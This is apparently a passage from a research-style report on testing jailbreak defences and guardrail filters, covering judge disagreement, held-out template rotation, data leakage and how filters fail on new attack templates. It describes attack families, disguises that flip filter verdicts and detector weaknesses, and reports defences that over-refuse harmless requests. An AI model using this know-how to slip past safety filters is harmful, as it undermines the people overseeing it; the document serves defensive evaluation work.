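Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, one of the models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker.

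The judges' order from lenient to strict changed with the template. The classifier counted far more successes than the third judge for translation and far fewer for fiction and persuasion. Even the search for refusal phrases wasn't always the most lenient. For persuasion against Vicuna, it counted 92% of requests as successes, while the third judge counted all of them. The search can miss successes because a model can include a refusal phrase and still give the answer.

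For Llama 2, the attack in the worst row was different under each judge: translation at 92% with the refusal phrases, PAIR at 60% with the classifier, and layers of fiction at 30% with the scoring instructions. A developer who used the refusal phrases would work on translation and might leave the fiction attack for later.

The third judge's results are the most plausible for translation, given what the researchers found in the responses, but nobody checked this judge against independent human labels in this experiment. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so the high rate for persuasion may partly reflect prompts that suit the judge. When an attack produced several responses to one request, the classifier saw only the one selected by a separate scoring model, while the other two judges could count a success on any of them.

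The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. With 50 requests per model, small gaps between attacks could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the gap between judges on the translation attack, where the first judge counted 144 successes out of 150 and the third counted 4.

Testers can guard against this without running new attacks, as long as they have saved the responses. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one popular judge and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. If that is too much work for every row, testers should start with the worst one. In the model table, T1 had six reported successes on the first set of requests and three on the second, so a person could check whether they were real by reading only nine responses.

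## How does a test with rotated templates work?

With careful judging and enough requests, a row gives an accurate success rate for its template. But developers often tune a defence on well-known templates and then test it on the same ones or close relatives. A low success rate may then mean only that the defence recognises those templates, which is little help against a new one.

Template rotation tests a defence on attack templates that were kept out of its tuning, then repeats the tuning and testing with different templates kept out. "Template rotation" is only a descriptive name, and papers usually use the terms held-out, unseen or out-of-distribution attacks.

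### Why a defence may learn the template

Suppose a developer trains a filter on 1,000 harmful prompts that all use the same five templates, along with harmless prompts that use none. A filter that recognises the five templates and ignores the requests will label every example correctly, so training won't push it to learn more. Test prompts from the same pool won't reveal the problem.

Real training data can come close to this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Many contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier, trained to identify each prompt's dataset from a language model's internal features, was right 96.6% of the time.

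Filters that screen responses have a similar problem. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined how two training sets label responses to harmful requests. In one set, no response containing a refusal was labelled "harmful", and in the other, only 0.58% were. When the researchers added a refusal phrase to the start of harmful responses, all seven filters they report on changed some verdicts to harmless.

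The most direct evidence concerns probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, with over 98% accuracy on new examples from the same sources. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content while keeping each sentence's structure.

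In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe wrongly flagged about 79% of these harmless rewrites. It flagged only 4% after GPT-4o rephrased them and kept the content harmless, so it was reacting mostly to phrasing. When asked directly, the language models classified at least 96.5% of the original prompts correctly, so they could recognise harm even though the probes had learned something else. However, these prompts were plain questions with no attack template.

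*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a real attack. The researchers studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The attack, SAA, combines a template with an optimised string of characters. The published SAA prompts all carried the same request, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests. On Llama 3, MTK detected 0.7% of these prompts with the string and 96.9% without it.

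They then replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in SAA's form. Detection of the published SAA prompts on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while swapping in ordinary harmful prompts instead had no effect. But average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding a known attack to a defence's reference data can therefore weaken the defence against other attacks.

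For refusal-trained models, the evidence is less direct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from training requests and studied the remaining wording. In the model's internal representation, harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to this remaining wording than harmless requests it answered. This correlation doesn't prove that the wording caused the refusals.

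*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that the open model OLMo-2-7B refused a harmless question whose grammatical pattern appears 87 times in the jailbreak part of its tuning data. The question also used a violent word figuratively, which could explain the refusal. In a stronger test, the researchers added text typical of an unrelated part of the tuning data to 1,000 requests, and the refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5% in one condition. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that a question's opening word could push safety-tuned image-and-text models towards answering harmful questions or refusing harmless ones.

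By contrast, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a classifier that separately identifies whether a prompt is disguised and whether its request is harmful. It got both right for 94% of test prompts, but those prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the classifier could have relied on that dataset's phrasing.

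Fomin tested whether dataset-specific features explained his classifiers' errors on unfamiliar data. He removed 14 suspicious features from one classifier, and its performance barely changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the errors. Some defences clearly depend on wording, but a developer has to test each one to find out whether it does.

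### The procedure

Suppose the testers have 20 templates, four from each of five families.

1. They fix the test requests, the judge and the attempt budget. The test requests must not appear in the tuning data, or the defence could do well by remembering them.
2. They divide the templates into three sets: three families for tuning, one for development and one for testing. The development set is for choosing settings, such as how suspicious a prompt must look before a filter blocks it.
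3. They tune the defence, choose its settings and freeze it.
4. They run every test template on every test request, and do the same with the tuning templates for comparison.
5. They make a different family the test set and tune again from the beginning. They repeat this until each family has been the test set once. Each repetition is a fold.
6. They report the results of every fold and point out the worst.

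If the average rates in the five folds were 4%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 38%, the overall average would be 12%. A developer who ran only one randomly chosen fold would have a four in five chance of missing the family with the 38% rate. Each fold also needs its own breakdown by template.

Freezing the settings before the test matters because small changes can have large effects. On Llama 2, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts at a setting that also flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly stricter setting, which flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it detected every SAA prompt. A tester who adjusted the setting after seeing the results could report either detection rate.

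The harmless prompts used to choose the setting should also resemble those of real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection, but it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that chose one setting with few false alarms and used it for every dataset.

Rotation measures how well a tuning method carries over to new templates. Each fold produces a different defence, and if the developer tunes the final product on all 20 templates, it will differ from every one of them. The final product therefore still needs a test with templates from outside the 20. Outsiders usually can't retune a commercial defence, so they can't run a full rotation, but they can test the defence with templates the developer is unlikely to have seen.

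Retuning takes minutes for simple classifiers like Fomin's but could take a lot of compute for a large model. One run per fold may also not be enough. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's reference prompts, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. A poor result on one fold could therefore come from an unlucky draw or a difficult family.

An early example, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), used ten folds and held out one attack method in each. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used four folds to test a detector for a related problem: attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the unseen attacks in every fold, with no false alarms.

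That result is impressive, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool. A detector that had learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would also score almost perfectly. Testers can guard against this by including harmless prompts from new sources. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this in one test, using harmless prompts chosen because they look like attacks.

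### How new is a new template?

Papers use "unseen" for anything from a few changed words to a completely different strategy, so the meaning of a good result depends on what the testers held out.

| Held out | What a low success rate supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of tuning templates | The defence doesn't rely on exact phrases | Other templates |
| Whole templates from familiar families | Tuning carries over to other templates that use the same strategy | Other strategies |
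| A whole family | Tuning carries over to a strategy it didn't include | Strategies missing from the test |
| Templates that appeared after the defence was frozen | The defence handles some attacks its developers couldn't have tuned on | Later attacks, and attacks designed for this defence |

A defence that fails against light rewordings of the templates it was tuned on has learned very little. Failure against an unfamiliar family of templates is less surprising, but just as useful to an attacker.

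Some tests use requests that weren't in the training data but keep the attack method the same. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained models on 100 HarmBench requests disguised by PAIR and tested them on 100 different requests in the same format. PAIR writes new text for each request, so the wording changed too. Still, a good result on this test wouldn't show that the training helps against other attack methods.

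A test can be easier when the classifier has trained on a dataset similar to the one held out. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, his classifier recognised 71.1% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of plain harmful requests. When he held out both together, it recognised only 44.6%. For two jailbreak datasets, holding out both lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%, so testers can't assume that two datasets are similar just because they have the same label.

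A template posted after the freeze may only reword an old one, so testers should still compare it with the tuning templates.

### Telling the template from the request

A two-by-two test combines known and new templates with harmful and harmless requests. Both sets of templates should be tested with the same requests, and each template should be used with both harmful and harmless ones. The invented results below show the share of requests refused, assuming every response is either a refusal or a full answer.

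| | Known template, harmful | Known template, harmless | New template, harmful | New template, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before tuning | 35% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Defence C | 98% | 85% | 31% | 5% |
| Defence D | 96% | 6% | 88% | 6% |

If a test used only harmful requests in known templates, defence C would look better than D, with an attack success rate of 2% compared with 4%. The other columns show that C has learned to recognise the wording of the known templates. It refuses 85% of harmless requests in those templates and answers 69% of harmful requests in new ones. D mostly responds to the request itself, whatever the template.

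The row for the model before tuning is needed to check whether the new templates are stronger than the known ones. Here they are slightly stronger, but C's tuning raised refusals of harmful requests by 63 points in known templates and by only one point in new ones. D's tuning raised them by 61 points in known templates and 58 in new ones.

A different defence might refuse nearly everything in all four columns. It may have learned to treat all disguised prompts as suspicious, or it may refuse too many requests whether or not they are disguised. Sending the harmless requests without a template would distinguish these explanations.

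A company could reasonably decide to block every prompt that uses a known jailbreak, since few ordinary users need one. C's 85% refusal rate for harmless requests would then be acceptable. But its failure against new templates would be just as serious, so the company should describe C as a filter for known templates.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides much of the material for such a test. Its WildJailbreak dataset contains harmful and harmless requests, each in both plain and disguised form. It includes disguised harmless prompts because training only on disguised harmful ones could make a model refuse too much. A tester would still have to sort the disguises into those known to the defence being tested and those new to it.

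*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) measures attack success on disguised harmful prompts and refusals on disguised harmless ones, but the two sets of prompts come from different datasets. A difference between the two rates could therefore come from the disguises as well as the requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model refused harmless requests in jailbreak-like prompts 17.5% of the time. Without the other columns, that rate could reflect wording dependence or general caution.

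### One template per request

Some testing tools vary the templates in a way that resembles rotation but measures something different. Promptfoo's *Jailbreak Templates Strategy*, a documentation page for a tool that tests language-model applications, describes a library of 67 fixed templates from 2022 and 2023. By default, the tool applies one template to each test case.

If testers assign one template to each request at random, the overall success rate estimates the average rate. Against the invented defence A, which is very weak against only template X out of 20 templates, 100 requests would produce about 5.45 successes on average. Only about five of those requests would use template X, and the total would not show how many of them succeeded unless the testers also counted successes by template.

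With 67 templates and 100 requests, each template would get about 1.5 trials on average and have a 22% chance of never being used. Promptfoo users can apply more templates to each case. Ten per case would turn 100 cases into 1,000 tests, or about 15 per template if the tool spread them evenly.

Assigning templates at random is an easy way to estimate average attack success, but a model trained after 2023 may already have seen many of the templates in a public library from around that time. Promptfoo recommends its library for quick baseline tests and for checking resistance to known jailbreaks, and suggests other methods for attacks that adapt to the model.

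### Leaks and worn-out tests

Held-out templates lose their value if copies or close variants get into the tuning data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a detector on one public dataset and took its test jailbreaks from another collection, which it describes as distinct from the training data. But the training dataset had drawn its jailbreaks from that same collection. Even if no prompt appears in both sets, they could share templates.

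Searching for identical prompts won't catch a template that appears on both sides of the split, because the prompt changes with the request it carries. Testers should remove the requests, compare what remains, and put all versions of a template on the same side. Fomin checked across datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, so testers need to check those too.

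Leaks from public benchmarks are harder to trace. Even if a developer leaves a published template out of the safety tuning, the web text originally used to train the underlying model may have included it. Private templates avoid this at first, but testers who send them to a company's hosted model may be giving that company a copy.

A private set also becomes less reliable when developers test against it repeatedly, even if they never see a template. Luck can make the best of many versions look better than it is, as it can make the worst of many templates look worse. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a defence, all with a true attack success rate of 20%, and makes 100 attempts on each. If chance affects each version independently, the best one will show a rate of about 13%, and the developer would report a seven-point improvement that doesn't exist. This false improvement grows as the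 developer tries more versions.

Published results may already contain some of this luck. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices. The seeds in the official release were, on average, the best at separating attacks from harmless prompts for three models and the second best for the fourth. The researchers don't speculate about how the developers chose those seeds.

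Testers can keep the private set useful for longer by limiting how often developers may use it and by returning only an overall result. They should also record how many versions of the defence each developer has tried. They should test the final version on templates that nobody has used to choose between versions. Once developers have used those results to improve the defence, the templates belong in the development set, and the next test needs new ones.

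## What happens to tuned defences when the templates are new?

Most published tests of this question compare a finished defence's results on familiar and new prompts, without doing a full rotation. Reported drops range from a few points to nearly sixty, but the familiar and new prompts often differ in more than their templates.

### A drop of 57 points

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are language models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell much less, to 49.7% on the new ones.

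Young concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be the better choice where people expect new attacks.

Comparing accuracy across the two sets can mislead, because accuracy counts harmless prompts passed as well as harmful ones caught, and the sets contain very different shares of each. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A filter that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Its accuracy would fall by 31 points even though it caught no attacks in either set.

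(The harmless rows in Young's dataset table add up to 610, but the table gives a total of 510. The smaller number fits the 1,445 prompts and the published accuracies, so the calculations here use it.)

For nine of the ten filters, Young also publishes separate results for all harmful and all harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each filter caught in each set. Only the results for the ten new harmless prompts are missing, so the table assumes the filters did as well on those as on harmless prompts in general. If that's wrong, the figures in the last column could change by up to about 7 points.

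| Filter | Published drop in accuracy (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
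| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

Most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop occurred because the new set had fewer harmless prompts for it to get right. Accounting for this shrinks the drop to about 3 points. The filter was weak on both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and slightly larger than published.

The four filters with the smallest drops in harmful prompts caught had less room to fall, since none of them caught more than 59% of the public harmful prompts. Choosing a filter by the size of its drop would therefore favour mediocre filters. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B dropped 39 points but still caught 44% of the new harmful prompts, close to LlamaGuard-3-1B's 50%. It also misjudged only 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 36% for LlamaGuard-3-1B. Most developers would probably prefer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B despite its larger drop.

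According to Young, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let through 12.5%. For the remaining 38% or so, it presumably gave no verdict that his software could read. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like an ordinary chatbot. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this 13.6% of the time. How well these filters protect a real product would depend on what the product does when a filter gives no verdict.

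### New subjects as well as new templates

Even when harmful and harmless prompts are separated, the cause of Qwen3Guard's poor performance remains unclear, because the new prompts also differ in what is being requested. Many are framed as academic research or corporate security work, and some of the published examples are customer-service requests, such as a plea for a refund after a shop's return period has ended. There is no obvious reason for a filter trained to catch weapons, violence and cybercrime to block a refund request.

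The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, so they applied Young's standard consistently, but the filters' developers may have had a different standard in mind. For prompts framed as corporate business, the filters gave the wrong verdict 96.8% of the time, and the best filter caught only a quarter of them. Such a uniform failure could mean that the framing works against all the filters, or that most developers never intended to block these questions.

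The results by category also cast some doubt on the idea that the filters had memorised public attacks. The filters were wrong on 8.9% to 27.8% of the plain requests from JailbreakBench, depending on the category, but on 55% and 57% of the prompts in the two public jailbreak collections. The prompts that at least seven of the ten filters got wrong included many role-play jailbreaks, such as DAN prompts, that had been public for years.

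Qwen3Guard is a better candidate for memorisation because it caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts. Young raises this possibility but accepts that his data can't prove it. He also notes that the new prompts may favour styles that the researchers expected to work. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result but large enough to matter for the filters with small drops.

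Testers could isolate the effect of the templates by putting the public requests into new ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90% of them, the unfamiliar subjects would be a more likely cause of its drop to 30% than the new templates.

### Changing the filter's instructions

In another test, Young kept the prompts the same and changed the instructions that tell the filter how to classify them. He gave each of five filters seven versions of the instructions, including formats designed for other filters. This test is easy to confuse with a test of new attack templates.

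| Filter | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

A filter can give the same verdicts under any instructions and still rely on the wording of familiar attacks. Qwen3Guard has the narrowest range here and the largest drop on new prompts. This counts against Young's interpretation of a narrow range as a sign that a filter understands harm and doesn't just match patterns.

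The test is more useful as a warning about comparing filters, because a tester who used one format for all of them could make ShieldGemma-2B look 20 points better or worse, depending on the format.

### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger failure. The paper introduces a small filter, also called GuardNet, and compares it with other detectors. One of these, protectai-v2, had an F1 score of 1.000 on a set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on another set of 200. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that catches nothing scores 0.

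The first set overlaps with public data, and the second, JBB-Behaviors, was supposed to be unseen. Neves and colleagues conclude that protectai-v2 had memorised known attacks and failed completely on later ones.

However, JBB-Behaviors, JailbreakBench's list of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, contains no attack templates. A detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak would find none in a plain harmful request, however well it recognised new templates. Protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, as we would expect from a detector that reacts only to signs of a jailbreak. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to block every kind of harmful request, but it isn't evidence about how the detector handles new templates.

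Calling these requests "unseen" is also debatable. Young counted the same list as public, and his filters made the fewest mistakes on it.

The F1 of zero probably comes from a fixed threshold (the score above which the detector flags a prompt), although Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 at any threshold. A detector that flagged all 200 prompts would catch every harmful request and be right half the time, which gives an F1 of 0.667, so the best F1 can't be lower than that.

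GuardNet's own F1 on JBB-Behaviors was 0.714, only a little better than the baseline of flagging everything. At that setting, it caught 85% of the harmful requests and flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

### Attack templates in the training data

Developers can sometimes check directly whether test templates appeared in training. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched the training data of their own filter for copies of their test prompts. The filter has 0.6 billion parameters and works in Russian and English.

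The filter caught 80.6% of the prompts in S-Eval, a public set of attacks. It caught 99.6% of the prompts in one category, instruction jailbreaks, which uses public templates that appeared word for word in the training data. It caught 78.4% of the remaining 9,000 prompts.

The overall figure fell by only 2.2 points because the category was small. The difference between the categories was much larger, as the filter missed 0.4% of attacks with the leaked templates and 21.6% of the others. The filter may have caught more of the first group because it was trained on those templates, or because that kind of attack was easy to catch anyway. Comparing it with a similar filter trained without the templates would help separate the two explanations.

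Deleting copies of training prompts from a test set may not be enough to test a filter on new attacks. The filter caught all but 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. At least 27.1% of this test set overlapped with the training data, but removing the overlapping prompts changed the detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Oblakov and colleagues don't treat this as reassurance, because the training data included material from the same source and the remaining prompts may also have resembled it.

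The rate was lower, at 88%, when the same attacks were translated into English. The filter may have benefited from familiar wording in Russian, or it may be worse at English. The search for copies can't help here because it doesn't detect translated prompts.

They also set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development began and tested the finished filter on them once. It missed 9.0% of the attacks, compared with 11.4% of harmful requests on one of the sets they had used during development. But it also wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 harmless chatbot replies in the dialogues (56%), compared with 4.3% of harmless replies on the development set. The rate of missed attacks doesn't reflect these errors, which may have occurred because many of the new replies continued a role-play without giving harmful content.

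### Defences that held up

In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a defence that did much better on attacks it hadn't trained on. They broke thirteen jailbreak methods down into 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating text, which they call meta-operations. They then trained language models to look for these manipulations in a prompt, work out what the prompt was really asking for, and refuse if the request was harmful. A second round used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and gave a bonus for identifying manipulations outside the original list.

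Cognitive-Driven Defense (CDD) was tested against three attacks that mostly use manipulations from the list and four that don't. On Qwen2.5-7B, with requests from JailbreakBench, the first three had success rates of 0% (PAIR), 1.0% (ReNeLLM) and 1.0% (CodeAttack). The rates for the other four were 2.5% (FunctionAttack), 3.9% (QueryAttack), 4.1% (SeqAR) and 6.3% (FlipAttack).

The new attacks were also stronger without a defence, succeeding 92% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the familiar ones. To adjust for this, the last two columns of the table show the average success rate under each defence divided by the average without one.

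| Defence | Average, 3 familiar attacks | Average, 4 new attacks | Share of undefended rate, familiar | Share of undefended rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| STAIR | 36.0% | 47.9% | 53% | 52% |
| R2D | 7.0% | 29.1% | 10% | 32% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.3% | 9.8% | 6% | 11% |
| CDD | 0.7% | 4.2% | 1% | 5% |

STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety, blocks about the same proportion of new attacks as of familiar ones. Its 12-point loss on the new attacks is therefore entirely due to their greater strength. R2D, another defence that relies on reasoning, blocks a smaller proportion of the new attacks, but this doesn't show that it learned particular templates. Pu and colleagues used CDD's list to label attacks as familiar or new, and applied those labels to every defence, whatever the other defences had trained on.

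Qwen2.5-7B refused 8.2% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests with CDD and 15.1% without it, so CDD's low attack success rates don't come from refusing everything. Those requests don't use the attack templates, however, so CDD may still refuse most prompts that look disguised.

It is also uncertain how new the four attacks were. In a further experiment, Pu and colleagues trained on manipulations from two or three of five attack methods and tested on the rest, which comes closer to a rotation. The training helped against the omitted attacks, especially when the manipulations came from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which hide requests in a similar way to FunctionAttack. Manipulations from PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. So at least part of CDD's success may come from similarities between the familiar and new attacks.

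*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports near-perfect results on attack families left out of training, but those attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, which may be easier to detect. Fomin tested classifiers on malicious prompts in general, holding out one dataset at a time, and found that they did worse on the held-out dataset. According to Neves and colleagues' summary, ordinary tests overstated the classifiers' AUC, a measure of how well they rank malicious prompts above harmless ones, by up to 8.4 points.

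### Training without any attack templates

Tehabsim and colleagues tested a more extreme case by training a probe on the 1,600 reference prompts that the detector MTK uses, none of which came from the twelve attack families in the test. The table shows the average share of attacks that the probe detected when set to flag about 5% or 1% of real users' harmless prompts.

| Model | Average detected, 5% setting | Average detected, 1% setting | SAA detected, 5% setting |
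|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Mistral | 50.6% | 28.6% | 46.6% |
| Vicuna | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0% |

The probe clearly learned something that carries over to new attacks. On Llama-3, it detected more than two-thirds of attacks on average, but none from SAA.

A much cruder method, a check for improbable text, filled this gap. SAA's optimised strings look like nonsense, so the check caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models and a quarter of them on the fourth. It caught only 12% to 25% of attacks on average, because most attacks read like normal text. Despite this poor average, a developer who already had the probe would gain more from adding the check than from adding another detector that also misses SAA. The probe and the check would have to share the limit on false alarms, so each would need a stricter setting than in these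 tests.

### Keeping up with new templates

A developer can also retrain a defence as new templates appear. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

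This decline is gentler than most of those above, partly because the test reused templates. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on one sharing website. Each day the researchers chose ten, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and paired each with a different harmful request, so a template could appear many times after the detector had learned it.

This imitates the traffic a company might see, but it makes the 5.5% an average weighted by popularity, which could hide a new template that the detector missed every time.

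Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, adding its own labels for that week's prompts to its training data. At a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining with correct labels from people also gave 99.7%.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if the detector recognises enough of each new template to label it correctly. If it mistakes a completely new kind of attack for harmless text, retraining could reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on gradual change, which is what they found in 2023.

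For sudden changes, they built a monitor that tests whether a jailbreak can be reused. When a response looks harmful, the monitor removes the request from the prompt and tries the remaining text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm. If the responses cover at least five types of harm, it treats the text as a jailbreak. The monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, so it was less accurate than the retrained detector on the 2023 data, but it was better at finding automated attacks that looked nothing like the training examples.

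The monitor needs a harmful response before it can start, so it can't stop the first use of a template. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then decide what to add to the training data.

Piet and colleagues object that Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening both prompts and responses, doesn't deal with changes in jailbreaks over time. The objection applies only if the filters are left unchanged, and a developer could retrain them too. Piet and colleagues chose to work on a separate detector because a filter is much cheaper to update than the model it protects.

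None of these tests let attackers adapt their methods to the defence. Young cites research in which adaptive attacks succeeded nearly every time against leading safety-trained models.

### Which training choices went with smaller drops?

CDD offers the clearest comparison because Pu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B after each stage of training. After training on worked examples, the four new attacks still succeeded 24.6% of the time on average, although ReNeLLM and CodeAttack succeeded less than 5% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average for the new attacks to 14.9%, and reinforcement learning with a bonus for finding unlisted manipulations lowered it to about 4%.

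The last row of their comparison repeats the results for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, apparently by mistake, so the 4% here comes from their main results for Qwen2.5-7B. With either set of numbers, rewarding the model for looking beyond known manipulations was associated with a much smaller gap between familiar and new attacks.

More varied training data also seems to help. The first version of GuardNet had an F1 of 0.46 on unfamiliar data. Neves and colleagues added datasets with more languages and attack types, and the score rose to 0.87 with the same type of network. Measures to discourage memorisation, with no new data, added only 0.05. When they later removed some datasets for licensing reasons, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered only 0.02. The versions weren't compared in a controlled experiment, and some of the added data may have resembled the test data. But the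 pattern suggests that longer training doesn't easily make up for missing kinds of attack.

Adding examples of one attack is less dependable because it can lower detection of others. Besides the trade-offs on Llama-3 and Mistral described in the previous section, Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar one on Vicuna. Adding SAA-style examples to MTK's reference data raised its detection of SAA from 1.1% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. A developer who uses this method to improve detection of the worst-detected family therefore needs to retest all the others.

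Even small differences between training and test disguises can matter. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro had trained on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, but the test converted a few letters differently, and the filter missed 67.5% of harmful requests in that form. After Oblakov and colleagues matched the training to the test and adjusted the mix of examples, it missed 12.5%. Because of that match, the keyboard-layout result is now less useful as a test of new disguises. Informal rewrites remained outside the training data, and the final version missed 30.7% of them, compared with 4.1% of the same requests in their original form.

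The effect of model size is unclear. Young suggests that smaller filters may generalise better, because ShieldGemma-2B and LlamaGuard-3-1B had higher overall accuracy than the larger versions. But on harmful prompts alone, ShieldGemma-2B's catch rate fell by 26 points on the new set, while ShieldGemma-9B's fell by about 9. LlamaGuard-3-1B's catch rate also fell more than LlamaGuard-3-8B's, though the larger model's rate was already so low that it had little room to fall.

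## Which figure should a decision rest on?

Developers, customers and regulators read test results in order to decide something, and different decisions call for different figures.

| Decision | Main figure | Read it together with |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two defences | Each defence's worst-template rate on the same held-out templates | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Choosing what to patch | The fall in union coverage that a patch would bring | How much harm each template makes possible |
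| Releasing a model | The upper confidence limit for the worst held-out template | The cost of finding a template that works |
| Estimating harm from ordinary misuse | An average weighted by how often people use each template | How serious the requests are |

Except for ordinary misuse, these choices assume that attackers end up using the templates that work best.

### Do attackers converge on the best template?

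The case for using the worst-template rate depends on three claims: anyone can copy a working template, attackers share templates, and a template that gets one request answered can get others answered too. If all three are true, most serious attempts will use the most effective template available, and the equal-weight average will not reflect their success rate.

An attack prompt is easy to copy, but it stops working once developers block it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from 67 components, mostly drawn from papers, code repositories and online communities. FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a person could find some of these components in about fifteen minutes with a web search. The researchers usually rewrote what they found, because they expected companies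 to have blocked the exact prompts. It is therefore safer to assume that attackers can copy a strategy than that they can copy a fixed text.

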